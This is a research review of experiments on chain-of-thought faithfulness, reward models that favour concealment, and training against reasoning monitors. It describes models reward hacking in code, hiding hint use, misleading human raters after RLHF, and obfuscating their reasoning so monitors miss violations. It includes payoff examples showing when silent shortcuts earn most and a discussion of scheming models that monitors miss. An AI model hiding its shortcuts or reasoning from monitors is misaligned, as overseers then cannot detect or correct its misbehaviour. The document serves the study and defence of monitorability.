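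In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) found a similar preference even where nobody had forbidden the cue. They ran hint tests on three reasoning models, which are trained by reinforcement learning to write long reasoning. From each model they collected pairs of responses that gave the same cued answer to the same question, only one of which described the cue's influence. They prompted GPT-4o to act as a reward model and rate each response from 0 to 10 for how well it followed the user's instructions.

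Leaving out ties, GPT-4o preferred the concealing response in 63% of pairs from Gemini's reasoning model and 71% of pairs from Qwen's. A judge that was merely blind to concealment would prefer it about half the time. The preference was also strong for two cues, a professor's opinion and a black square beside one option, whose prompts didn't tell the model to avoid bias. Some other prompts did, which might explain why GPT-4o favored concealment in those cases.

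Chua and Evans suggest that a reward model with no information that the answer changed may treat an honest mention of the cue as a hallucination. Users may also prefer simple, confident responses to reasoning that hesitates and backtracks. Length could be another factor, since the concealing response was the shorter one in 69% to 82% of pairs. GPT-4o may therefore have penalized the length and hesitation that came with an admission more than the admission itself. A policy trained on these preferences would learn to leave out admissions in either case. But Chua and Evans did not train one, and GPT-4o with a short prompt is only a stand-in for the reward models that developers use.

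In the experiments by Ferreira and colleagues, explanations probably became less faithful mostly because the reward model couldn't detect unfaithfulness, rather than because it penalized admissions. In Math Book, the policy made so few admissions to begin with that penalizing them could have had little effect. In BiasQA, best-of-16 sampling with the larger reward model raised admissions and stereotypical answers almost in proportion, with 0.41 admissions per stereotypical answer before selection and 0.42 after. A judge that couldn't detect unfaithfulness would produce the same result. For the smaller policy, the ratio fell from 0.49 to 0.39, so the reward model may have discouraged admissions there as well. These ratios are rough because the model that detected admissions made many mistakes in BiasQA, but they suggest that much of the problem would remain if a developer only stopped penalizing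 honesty.

### Telling the reward model what changed the answer

To help the reward model detect when a response relied on the cue, Ferreira and colleagues reran the prompt without the cue and gave the reward model the result. If the answer changed, they added a disclaimer to the response, such as "I acknowledge that I used the SOLUTIONS part of the MATH BOOK." They did not change the reward model.

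Two versions were tested. The broad version adds the disclaimer whenever the two answers differ. The narrow version adds it only if the response with the cue gives the correct or stereotypical answer and the response without the cue does not. The narrow version is more precise, but the developer has to know which answer the cue favours. The table gives the percentage of unfaithful explanations from Llama-3.1-8B after DPO.

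| Reward used in training | Math Book, greedy | Math Book, majority of 16 | BiasQA, greedy | BiasQA, majority of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 24.8 | 27.2 | 13.7 | 14.1 |
| Smaller reward model | 25.7 | 34.0 | 13.2 | 9.8 |
| Smaller, broad disclaimer | 24.5 | 33.6 | 8.0 | 2.4 |
| Smaller, narrow disclaimer | 22.8 | 31.6 | 7.4 | 3.9 |
| Larger reward model | 27.2 | 33.9 | 20.8 | 25.0 |
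| Larger, broad disclaimer | 28.3 | 35.2 | 10.7 | 7.5 |
| Larger, narrow disclaimer | 23.6 | 32.5 | 12.3 | 11.7 |

The remedy worked well in BiasQA, where both versions made unfaithful explanations less common than before training, with either reward model. In Math Book, the broad version made almost no difference and the narrow one helped a little. The remedy also worked better in BiasQA under best-of-16 sampling. With the larger reward model, the narrow version removed 71% of the cue's contribution in BiasQA and 41% in Math Book, while the broad version removed 32% and 9%.

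The weak results in Math Book have two likely causes. When a question has several options, a model's answer often changes by chance, so the broad version also attaches disclaimers to wrong answers that the solutions did not influence. The reward model also strongly favors correct answers. In the test with 200 prompts, it scored correct responses above wrong ones even when the correct ones included an admission of using the solutions, so a copied answer could still outscore an honest mistake if the reward model gave the disclaimer too little weight.

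The information in the disclaimer does seem to be what helped, because the cue's contribution hardly changed when Ferreira and colleagues attached the disclaimer to every response. But the policies did not learn a general habit of obeying such instructions. The researchers tested the policies trained on Math Book with 300 questions about software, in the same format and with solutions in the prompt. With greedy decoding and the larger reward model, the solutions still added 17.4 points to accuracy after training with either disclaimer, compared with 17.3 after training without one.

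The remedy also targets any use of the cue, so a response that admits using the solutions gets the same disclaimer as one that hides it. The remedy therefore corresponds to the last row of the invented example. This makes sense when the cue is forbidden. But a model may reasonably consider a professor's opinion, and there a developer would want to penalize only concealed use. In the example, that would leave 15% of responses using the cue openly and 13% concealing it.

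Rerunning a prompt without the cue requires the developer to know what the cue is. In *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a signal that doesn't require this knowledge. After each step of the reasoning, they measured how concentrated the model's probabilities were on one answer. Models that relied on a hint or a flaw in the grading tended to commit to an answer early and write the rest of the reasoning afterwards. On mathematics problems with Qwen2.5-3B, the signal detected such responses with F1 scores of 0.73 to 0.91, while GPT-4o, given only the text, scored 0.60 to 0.64. On a code task with an explicit hint, the signal was hardly better than GPT-4o, at 0.633 against 0.627. Giving the signal to reward models made their preferences 8.28% more faithful by the researchers' measure. This supports the idea that much of the problem is that reward models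 can't see how the model reached its answer, though better preferences do not guarantee a more faithful policy after training.

### When people were the judges

Concern about rewarding good-looking explanations predates these experiments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model to imitate human ratings and then train the policy to score highly on it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how this training affects people's ability to recognize the policy's wrong answers. It did not measure whether explanations were faithful.

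In their main task, a 7-billion-parameter model had to choose between two answers to a question about a long story and argue for its choice. Raters had the story and three minutes to decide which answer was correct. The researchers trained the model against two reward models, one specific to the task and one built from general preferences between chatbot responses. Human approval rose by 6.0 points with the first and 9.4 points with the second, while accuracy barely changed. The share of wrong answers that raters accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with the first and from 46.7% to 70.2% with the second. Before training, the arguments often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards they were more consistent, and their invented quotations and statistics were more convincing.

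A programming task gave a similar result. Training rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, and raters could write their own tests. After training, raters accepted 47.9% of wrong programs, up from 29.6%. The trained model's programs were harder to read but often passed every test a rater tried.

A later paper, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, casts doubt on how far these results apply to normal training. It reports, based on the code, that neither reward model received the story. The policy received only the beginning, and GPT-4o estimated that this made 86% to 88% of the questions impossible to answer. Since the policy probably couldn't find the right answer to most questions and the reward models couldn't check it, the policy had little to learn except how to argue persuasively.

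Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the general reward model with the full story, a newer policy and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward rose. When they cut the story short again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The original result therefore depended on more than the missing text. The original paper's first author told them that human judges in earlier work had not had the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other help in checking the arguments.

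They repeated one of three set-ups and did not run a new study with human raters. The models Wen and colleagues trained did mislead people, but it is doubtful that well-designed RLHF would have the same effect. When the reward model's prompt included the story, the same kind of reward led to better answers, because the reward model could compare the argument with the facts. A text-only faithfulness judge can't be helped in the same way, because a longer prompt cannot give it the computation behind the answer.

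### Would it help to stop scoring the reasoning?

If judges reward concealment, a developer might prefer to score only the final answer. Chua and Evans proposed that reasoning models did better on their tests because they were trained this way. DeepSeek-R1, which learned mainly from rewards for correct answers, described the professor's influence in 59% of cases, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model. Writing about the professor may help a model weigh the opinion against other evidence, and a reward based only on the answer does not penalize this.

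The benefit seems limited. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) summarizes a study by Chen and colleagues in which training on outcomes made reasoning more faithful at first but soon stopped helping. Reasoning can also become quite misleading when no judge reads it, if the reward for the answer is flawed. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained three models on rewards that contradicted the prompt. In one task, the prompt set a word limit, but the models were rewarded only for exceeding it. They learned to write up to three times the permitted length, while reasoning mostly about how to stay within the limit.

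Their other tasks rewarded favouring one company's model when comparing responses, and writing code that passed some tests but not all of them. Across the three tasks, the models followed the flawed reward in 87% of responses on average, compared with 5% for copies trained on the correct reward. A monitor that read the reasoning flagged only 18% of the violations. Because the reward depended only on the output, no judge had punished the models for disclosing what influenced them, but they also had no incentive to disclose it.

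### How far this applies to a faithfulness judge

Unlike these reward models, a purpose-built judge could reward admissions. Chua and Evans used such a judge for their measurements and instructed it to accept a response only if it suggests that the model would have chosen differently without the cue. If the judge's score were used as a reward, it would favour the honest response in the pairs where GPT-4o tended to prefer the other one. However, the judge must be told which cue to look for.

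A judge whose rubric covers only general qualities, such as coherence, is more vulnerable. The results above apply to it to the extent that it favors plausible text as the reward models do. A developer can estimate how much it does so before training by testing it on pairs like those of Chua and Evans. Even a judge that always prefers the response with an admission can't reward admissions when no response in a group contains one.

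Ferreira and colleagues also applied fairly light optimization pressure in their experiments, and they suggest that feedback during training could make the problem worse. A purpose-built judge would start with better instructions, but under reinforcement learning the policy would keep adapting to whatever those instructions miss.

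## When does pressure on the written reasoning change only the words?

A faithfulness score is rarely the only reward in training, since the policy is also rewarded for its answers. The most reliable way to get a good answer may be one that some grader would penalize if the reasoning mentioned it. The policy can then switch to another method, or keep the same one and change only the written reasoning.

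A policy that writes computer programs might earn reward when a program passes a set of tests. Sometimes it can pass by exploiting a flaw in the tests without solving the problem, which researchers call reward hacking. A developer who finds the policy discussing such exploits in its reasoning might penalize that discussion, hoping that the exploits will stop too.

### Aligned, orthogonal or in conflict

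Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues (2026) proposed a way to predict the result before training. They divide the reward into two parts. One depends only on the final output, such as whether the program passes, and shapes the computation the policy uses to produce that output. The other depends only on the text of the reasoning and shapes the words.

The two rewards conflict if high-scoring text cannot describe the computation that earns a high output reward. A penalty for mentioning shortcuts creates a conflict when shortcuts are the best way to earn a high output reward. The rewards are orthogonal if some text can both score well and describe the computation accurately. A reward for writing in capital letters is orthogonal because a shortcut can be described as accurately in capitals as in lower case. The rewards are aligned if writing high-scoring text makes the policy do computation that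 improves its answer, as a reward for logically sound steps might. Kaufmann and colleagues predicted that only conflict would reduce monitorability.

Kaufmann and colleagues tested this on two tasks. In one, a model inserted a backdoor into code, and a monitor looked for reasoning about the backdoor. In the other, the model followed a series of coin flips to work out the final state, and the monitor looked for reasoning about the coin. They paired each task with several rewards on the reasoning. Monitorability collapsed under the rewards they had classified as conflicting and stayed high under the rest. The conflicting rewards were also harder to optimize, which they attribute to a strong tendency in language models to write out the steps they are using. This tendency may also explain why there was no sign of concealment in some earlier experiments that put pressure on the reasoning.

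The same reward on the reasoning can belong to different classes on different tasks. A length penalty conflicted with the coin task, where the model needs space to track the flips, but it might be harmless on a task that needs only two lines of reasoning. This could partly explain why Lewis-Lim and colleagues got mixed results when they trained models to reason in fewer words.

The classification assumes that the reasoning is transparent at the start and that the important computation happens in the text, so it does not cover influences that never appear there, like the patient's sex in the thyroid diagnoses. Orthogonality also makes honest text possible but does not guarantee it. Yan and Hewitt put no reward on the reasoning, so no conflict was possible, yet their monitor missed most of the violations.

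An ideal faithfulness judge could never conflict with the task, because it would give its top score to an accurate description of whatever computation the policy did. But a judge that mistakes plausibility for faithfulness could create a conflict. For example, if following the professor's opinion produces the best answers and the judge gives higher scores to a chemical derivation, no text can both earn the top score and accurately describe the computation.

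### A payoff example

Even an accurate faithfulness reward can fail to produce honest reasoning if another reward works against it. In a hypothetical example, an honest attempt at a programming problem passes 40% of the time, earning 0.4 on average, while a shortcut always passes and earns 1. If the policy takes the shortcut, it can either describe it in the reasoning or leave it out.

Suppose a solution that uses a shortcut earns a reward of 1, and a monitor deducts 0.8 if it catches the shortcut. The monitor catches every shortcut disclosed in the written reasoning and 10% of the undisclosed ones, so an undisclosed shortcut earns 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.92 on average. Alternatively, suppose a faithfulness judge adds 0.5 to the reward for an accurate account of how the policy reached its solution.

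| Added to the test reward | Honest attempt | Open shortcut | Silent shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Penalty of 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.92 |
| Bonus of 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.92 |

With the penalty alone, the policy earns the most reward by taking shortcuts and not mentioning them. With the bonus alone, it earns the most by disclosing them, so it still takes shortcuts, but a reader of its reasoning will know. With both, the bonus still goes only to accurate accounts, but the penalty lowers the reward for disclosing a shortcut to slightly below the reward for staying silent about it.

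The penalty may come from a part of training unrelated to faithfulness, such as a reward model that gives higher scores to responses without admissions. A developer who looks only at the faithfulness reward would miss the conflict.

A larger bonus could resolve it. Honest work beats a silent shortcut when the bonus exceeds 1 − 0.4 − 0.08 = 0.52, so a bonus of 0.6 would make honest work the best choice, at 1.0 against 0.92. This assumes that the judge never pays for a false account. If it pays the bonus on a share *e* of silent shortcuts, the bonus has to exceed

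0.52 / (1 − *e*).

The bonus needed is 0.65 if the judge accepts a fifth of silent shortcuts and 1.04 if it accepts half. If it accepts all of them, no bonus is large enough. A bonus that works at the start of training can therefore stop working as the policy learns to exploit the judge's errors.

The strength of training also matters. Suppose training changes the policy by the same formula as in the forbidden-cue example, where a smaller β means stronger training. Training can change which approach the policy takes, but not whether an honest attempt succeeds. Before training, the policy takes shortcuts half the time and admits 90% of them. The next table compares training with and without the penalty, and leaves out the bonus.

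| Training | Shortcuts without the penalty | Shortcuts with the penalty | Share of those admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| Light (β = 0.5) | 77% | 47% | 68% |
| Medium (β = 0.25) | 92% | 55% | 34% |
| Strong (β = 0.1) | 99.8% | 95% | 0.7% |

The penalty makes shortcuts rarer at every strength. Light training gives the developer a real improvement but loses some of the admissions. After strong training, the policy takes almost as many shortcuts as it would have without the penalty, but its reasoning hardly ever reveals them, whereas it would otherwise have admitted 90%.

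### What happened when graders saw the reasoning

Experiments at OpenAI produced much the same pattern. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) rewarded a coding model for passing tests without triggering a GPT-4o monitor that read its reasoning. Early in training, the model solved more problems honestly than a model trained without the monitor, and it cheated no more often. Later in training, it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor caught almost none of the cheating.

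*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The run did not contribute to any production model. During the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. These figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

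If those features track the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while acknowledged hacks would have fallen from 89 to 80. Anyone who counted the vocabulary would have thought that hacking had fallen by more than half.

Google also examined a comparable run from after the grader had lost access to the reasoning. Talk of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in the first one. The penalty may not have caused the rise in hacking, though. Baker and colleagues saw hacking increase steadily in a model with no such penalty, because hacking earned reward.

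Other accidents had less visible effects. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the reward in about 8% of training episodes, and the same error affected two earlier models. OpenAI later discovered that graders had seen the reasoning of several of its models during part of their training. It found that access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' rewards, and that the models' monitorability scores had stayed fairly constant.

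Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, reviewed this evidence in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI and judged that the investigation removed about 80% of the concern the accident would otherwise have raised. The remaining concern is about narrow effects. For one model, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the training episodes. If the model had mentioned a dangerous goal in 0.1% of those, and the grader had marked it down each time, 15 in every million training episodes would have been affected. In a training run of this size, that might be enough to teach the model to avoid that one subject, and a general monitorability score would not change. The reviewer put the chance that the training had suppressed concerning statements of this sort at perhaps 3%.

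These cases fit the idea that conflict and the strength of the pressure matter more than whether a grader has access to the reasoning. Google's grader penalized shortcuts, which the reasoning openly discussed. OpenAI's graders were apparently little affected by the reasoning, so they put little pressure on it.

### Can a reward on the output change the reasoning?

Hiding the reasoning from every grader does not fully protect it. In July 2025, lukemarks, jacob_drori and colleagues reported in *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT (Research Note)* that penalizing what a model tells the user can also change the reasoning it writes beforehand. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, on a puzzle rigged so that honest answers always failed. The model could pass only by tampering with the program that checked its answer or by looking up the answer there. A second model read the explanations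 that accompanied its actions, but not its reasoning, and deducted reward when the explanations discussed reading that program. Qwen3-4B then discussed this less often in its reasoning too, although it still depended on the program to pass.

The researchers call this feedback spillover and suggest two causes. The same network writes the reasoning and the output, so a habit it learns for one can carry over to the other. The output also depends on the reasoning before it, so reasoning that leaves out a subject tends to lead to an output that leaves it out too. When that output earns more reward, training reinforces both.

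Rohin Shah, a co-author of the classification described above, objected in the comments that the shortcut needed little or no reasoning, that the model could have learned something specific to the single task, and that no honest route to the reward existed. Shah added that the penalty was designed to cause concealment and was about as close to grading the reasoning as a penalty on outputs can be. Shah also did not find the size of the effect alarming. The judge's penalty, when applied to the reasoning, fell from about 0.32 to 0.13, but the pass rate was 11 points lower. That could mean that concealment makes a model less competitive, or that the penalty partly reduced the bad behaviour.

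lukemarks accepted the caveats about the set-up but questioned the last point. The original runs lasted 10,000 episodes. In a run of 40,000, the penalty on the reasoning fell to 0.05 and the pass rate was 87%, higher than the 82.6% average of the shorter runs. So the cost in performance may be temporary, though a single run is not much to go on. lukemarks added that the effect had not been hard to produce.

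A fuller paper, *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2026), added a setting closely resembling a hint test. The researchers chose the correct answer to each question at random and revealed it in a hint, such as a professor's opinion, so the model could do well only by using the hint. They penalized the model for mentioning the hint in its output. The model then also mentioned the hint much less in its reasoning, but still took its answers from it.

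The paper also tests two remedies. One uses separate models to write the reasoning and the output, and the other changes the training update so that reasoning gets no credit for leading to a safe-looking output. The remedies preserved monitorability without hurting performance in two of three settings. In the hint setting, using both kept mentions of the hint in the reasoning, but the model earned almost no reward.

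Some of Shah's objections still apply here, since the model again had no honest way to succeed and did not need to write about the hint to use it. In its article on Anthropic, Redwood Research suggests that training against the reasoning mostly changes how likely a model is to write something down, and does less to improve its ability to do without writing it. Spillover may work the same way. That does little to protect a hint test, because a model can follow a professor's opinion without mentioning it. In the payoff example, the penalty that discourages disclosure could apply only to the final answer and still undermine a faithfulness reward on the reasoning.

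Ordinary training may also make concealment easier. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over what its reasoning contains. If conflicting rewards are hard to optimize because models tend to write out their steps, they could become easier to optimize as models gain this control. OpenAI regards this control as an imperfect proxy for monitorability, but expects models to become harder to monitor as they become more capable.

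### Should developers leave the reasoning alone?

Baker and colleagues advise against strong optimization of the reasoning, even when it would improve the model. Holding back might mean deploying a somewhat weaker model or one that is more expensive to run, which they call a "monitorability tax". They could tell when their model began to hide its cheating only because they had built the tasks so that a program could detect the cheating. With such a check for every task, a developer could train against a monitor and stop in time. Most tasks have no such check, and faithfulness has no gold score either.

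The writer Zvi Mowshowitz takes a stricter position in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025). He argues that developers should train only on the final output, never on the reasoning or the verdict of any tool that inspects it, because they need that tool to detect misbehavior. Korbak and colleagues ask only that developers consider how their decisions affect monitorability. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends using monitorability scores to guide choices about algorithms, data and architecture, but adds that other considerations may override this advice.

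A probability argument supports the strict rule. *When should we train against a scheming monitor?* considers models that may be scheming, or only pretending to share their developer's aims. Suppose a developer thinks a model is 70% likely to be aligned, 20% likely to be a schemer that the monitor would catch, and 10% likely to be a schemer that it would miss. If training removes the detectable schemers and does nothing else, the chance of an aligned model rises to 70/80, or 87.5%, but the chance of an undetectable schemer rises from 10% to 12.5%, and the monitor can no longer detect any schemers. If the developer had used the monitor only for detection, there would have been a 20% chance of catching a schemer, and the developer could then have started again.

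The argument's weak point is its assumption that training only filters models. Training a model not to misbehave in ways the monitor catches might also make it less inclined to misbehave in ways the monitor misses. In this example, the chance of an undetectable schemer would fall below 10% if training turned more than a fifth of the undetectable schemers into aligned models, but nobody knows whether it would. Similarly, *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* tentatively concludes that developers should be more open to training on a proxy for good behaviour. It accepts that such training partly selects for hidden misbehaviour, but argues that it can also produce the behaviour developers want.

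A blanket rule has other drawbacks. It would prohibit rewarding accurate reasoning as well as penalizing the admission of a shortcut, although the two have opposite effects in the payoff example. It could also distract from other causes of the same harm. Redwood Research, in its review of the OpenAI accident, considers it very plausible that spillover and training on the outputs of earlier models do more damage than the small amount of accidental grading did. It warns activists and company staff against focusing too much on that one practice.

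There is now some direct evidence that training on the reasoning can make it easier to monitor. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a reward for reasoning that is informative about the model's own output, measured by mutual information (how much the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output). The reward requires neither labels nor a monitor. Training with it improved monitorability in three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, one of them through training against a monitor. In other models, it made monitors and probes better at predicting unsafe responses.

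This counts against the claim that any reward on the reasoning must damage it. But informative reasoning need not be faithful, since the invented chemistry also gives away the answer D. A reward for faithfulness therefore has to require more than informativeness. A developer who makes an exception for such a reward would also need to check every other reward in the same training run, including those on the final answer, for penalties on disclosing what an honest account would include.

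## What happened when models were trained directly on faithfulness scores?

Researchers have trained models on most kinds of faithfulness score, and the score they trained on has nearly always gone up. Other measures of faithfulness sometimes rose with it and sometimes fell, depending mainly on what other ways the policy had to earn the reward. Most of the detailed evidence concerns scores based on how answers change, and runs that rewarded a judge's verdict on the text have been less informative so far.

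### Rewarding reasoning that predicts other answers

Hase and Potts ran the most thorough of these experiments. Their method, Counterfactual Simulation Training, rewards reasoning that helps a simulator predict the policy's answer to a changed question.

In the main setting, the original question includes a hint and the changed one omits it. The policy answers both, and its reasoning on the hinted question counts as faithful if the simulator correctly predicts its answer to the changed question. A comparison simulator makes the same prediction from the answer alone, and the difference between the two predictions shows whether the reasoning helped, misled or made no difference.

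Next, an untrained copy of the policy rewrites each unfaithful trace to state the hint's influence. The copy gets up to ten attempts to write a version that leads the simulator to the right prediction. If 80% of traces are faithful to begin with and rewriting fixes 90% of the rest, 98% of the questions have a good example to learn from.

Training then makes the faithful trace *t⁺* more likely and the unfaithful trace *t⁻* less likely. Apart from a small constant, it minimizes

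−*R* log *p*(*t⁺*) − 0.4 *R* log(1 − *p*(*t⁻*)),

where *p* is the policy's probability of writing a trace together with its answer. The weight *R* is 5 for reasoning that changed whether the simulator was right. Hase and Potts then collect fresh answers from the updated policy and repeat the process for up to six rounds, by which time the policy fits its training examples about as well as it can.

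In one example, a woman asks whether it was wrong to eat the last donut, which her husband had been saving, and the user adds that they think the answer is no. The policy, gpt-oss-120b, answered "no" when the prompt included that remark and "yes" when it didn't. Before training, its reasoning mentioned the user's opinion but gave only moral grounds for the answer. After training, the model first wrote that the act was inconsiderate, then wrote, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective."

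To measure the effect, Hase and Potts treat the simulator as a monitor that has to detect when a hint changed the answer. Recall is the share of changed answers it detects, and specificity is the share of unchanged answers it correctly leaves alone. The G-mean combines them:

G-mean = √(recall × specificity).

Ordinary accuracy would be misleading. If hints change only 10% of answers, a monitor that never reports a change is 90% accurate, but its G-mean is zero. A policy that attributed every answer to the hint would also get zero, because the monitor would have perfect recall but zero specificity.

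On SNLI, a data set about whether one sentence follows from another, recall rose from 12% to 87% while false positives stayed below 3%. The G-mean rose by at least 31 points on all four data sets in the main experiment. The comparison simulator, which had no access to the reasoning, hardly improved, so the gain came from the reasoning text rather than from more predictable answers.

Much of the gain carried over to new material. The score of Qwen3-235B, a larger model, rose from 35% to 70% on six kinds of hint not used in training. A smaller model trained on general exam questions rose from 25% to 72% on medical exam questions. Accuracy usually changed by only one or two points. A simulator still measured faithfulness in these tests, so they cannot show whether a different kind of faithfulness measure would have improved too.

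### Did the policy learn to report its reasons?

The low rate of false positives is the best evidence that the policy learned more than a stock phrase. A policy that cited the hint as the reason for its answer on every hinted question would have misled the simulator whenever the hint made no difference.

Some evidence also suggests that models already have part of this ability. When Hase and Potts described the simulator test in Qwen3-235B's prompt, the G-mean rose by 11 points, compared with 36 after training.

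Still, the policy could have become easier to predict in two ways. It might be describing an influence that was always there, or it might have adopted a new routine in which it works out its own answer, notices that the hint differs, and openly defers to the hint. The donut example fits both. A reader can predict the other answer in either case, but only the first would show that the policy can report on computation outside the text. The training examples do not show which happened, because the rewriter wrote the admissions after the policy had answered.

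Hints that argue against an option are a harder test. One of them marked an option with a comment saying that it was incorrect and should not be shown to a language model. Training Qwen3-235B on such hints raised its G-mean only from 53% to 57%, while training on hints in favour of an option raised it from 34% to 72%. The hints against an option changed nearly as many answers (18%, compared with 22% for hints in favour). The model fitted its training examples perfectly but did not apply what it had learned to new questions.

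This is a little surprising, because the questions had only two options, so warning against A and recommending B push the policy in the same direction. A general ability to notice what changed an answer should cover both. Hase and Potts suspect that the cause is how language models handle negation. Whatever the cause, the policy seems to have learned to report one form of influence but not influence in general.

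They also trained on general counterfactuals, in which a language model writes a related question, for example by asking for the least instead of the most. They kept only questions for which the simulator had predicted the policy's answer poorly. With training on SNLI, the gain in the simulator's accuracy from seeing the reasoning as well as the answer rose from 1.5 points to 2.4, and on a set of questions about justice it rose from 1.5 to 3. On two other data sets, predictions improved only because the policy's answers had become easier to guess, and on general exam questions they did not improve. Training on hints did not help with these related questions, nor did training on them help with hints.

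A further experiment by Hase and Potts suggests why. They moved the hint into the changed question, so the policy had to explain in advance how a hint it had not received would affect it. It could not know which hint the simulator would see, so it guessed. For example, it might discuss how it would treat a comment marking the right answer, while the changed question actually contained a professor's opinion. The policy had learned to write the kind of text that earned the reward, but that text no longer helped the simulator.

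The reward is meant to make models disclose the influence of hints, but it can also increase that influence. The reasoning helps the simulator most when a hint has changed the answer, because the simulator would rarely guess this on its own. A policy can therefore earn more reward by following hints and saying so. Hase and Potts chose the weight of 5 partly because it kept the influence of hints roughly constant in their larger models, and they warn that a higher weight can increase it.

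### The same reward with and without rewriting

How a policy trains on a score may matter as much as the score. Hase and Potts compared their method with reinforcement learning alone, which sampled eight traces per question and had no rewritten examples. They used the same simulator reward for both and chose the type of simulator that best suited reinforcement learning.

With rewriting, the G-mean reached 78% after two hours, while reinforcement learning took more than ten hours to reach that score. On unseen hints, rewriting reached 81%, but reinforcement learning levelled off at about 67%, at least 11 points below its eventual score on familiar hints.

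Reinforcement learning also lengthened the reasoning from an average of 137 words to 187, while rewriting left it at 133. Hase and Potts infer that longer traces tended to be more faithful at the start and that reinforcement learning strengthened this link. An admission adds a few words, but the rewritten traces show that it does not require 50. This looks like a mild case of causal Goodhart failure, where a policy learns a feature that correlates with the desired quality but does not cause it.

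The likely reason is that if none of the eight traces mentions relying on the hint, reinforcement learning rewards whatever else happened to help the simulator. Rewriting gives the policy an example that does mention it, from the first round onward.

### Teaching admissions by example

An earlier method, verbalization fine-tuning, relied on such examples and used no faithfulness reward. In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) looked for questions on which a hint had changed Llama-3.1-8B's answer without the model mentioning it. They had Claude Sonnet 4 edit the reasoning Llama had written when it wasn't given the hint, so that it acknowledged the hint and ended with the hinted answer. They then trained Llama to imitate these edited traces for two kinds of hint.

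On other kinds of hint, admissions rose from 8% to 43%. Turpin and colleagues then ran reinforcement learning with a flawed reward for following hints to wrong answers, until the policy followed them more than 99% of the time. Admissions rose further, to 94%, although the reward gave no credit for them. Without the earlier examples, admissions reached only 11%.

| Preparation before the flawed reward | Admissions after it | Silent use of the hint, as a share of all responses |
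|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 88% |
| Examples that admit the hint | 94% | 6% |
| Examples that ignore the hint | 1% | 99% |

The last row shows a risk of training a model to ignore hints instead of disclosing their influence. The training worked at first, but the flawed reward brought the influence back, and by then the model almost never mentioned it.

Turpin and colleagues suggest that a policy that starts out discussing hints learns more easily to exploit them openly. In that case, the reward for answers and the habit of disclosure were aligned. The result is encouraging, but 94% is weaker evidence that the policy can detect when a hint matters, because hints determined nearly every answer by the end of training. A policy that always reported their influence would have been right almost every time. Hase and Potts, who did count false positives, found that verbalization fine-tuning raised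 gpt-oss-120b's G-mean by 5 points, compared with 27 for their own method.

Yan and Hewitt also got models to disclose flawed rewards in their reasoning without using a faithfulness score. Their training used written descriptions of what the reward favoured.

### Reasoning that other models can finish

Sivakumaran and colleagues reward a policy when listener models can finish its reasoning and arrive at its answer. For a policy that answers *a*, the reward is

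*r* = Σᵢ Σⱼ 1[ *a*ᵢⱼ = *a* ],

where *a*ᵢⱼ is the answer of listener *i* after receiving the reasoning up to cut *j*, and 1[ ] equals 1 if the answers match and 0 otherwise. Three listeners and three cuts give a reward from 0 to 9, whether or not the answer is correct.

Training on the listener reward alone lowered the policy's accuracy, by an average of 3.2 points for Qwen3-14B. Adding 3 points of reward for a correct answer did not help much. The listener reward still rose, though more slowly, but the correctness reward stagnated. The full method, REMUL, therefore trains for the two aims separately. It first trains on listener agreement with GRPO, then fine-tunes a small set of added weights on the correct answers, leaving the reasoning out of the loss.

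Sivakumaran and colleagues tested the results in three other ways, none of which was part of the listener reward: a hint test and two intervention measures. Early answering gives a high score if the model needs most of its reasoning to answer correctly. Inserted mistakes gives a high score if the mistakes lead the model to a wrong answer. For comparison, they trained another policy directly on the hint test. The table shows results for Qwen3-14B on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a set of difficult reasoning puzzles.

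| Reward | Accuracy | Hint admitted | Early answering | Inserted mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 31.3% | 56.7% (34 of 60) | 0.580 | 0.621 |
| Listener agreement | 28.4% | 61.8% (34 of 55) | 0.665 | 0.672 |
| Agreement plus correctness | 28.9% | 52.4% (33 of 63) | 0.574 | 0.614 |
| REMUL | 33.3% | 59.3% (35 of 59) | 0.626 | 0.661 |
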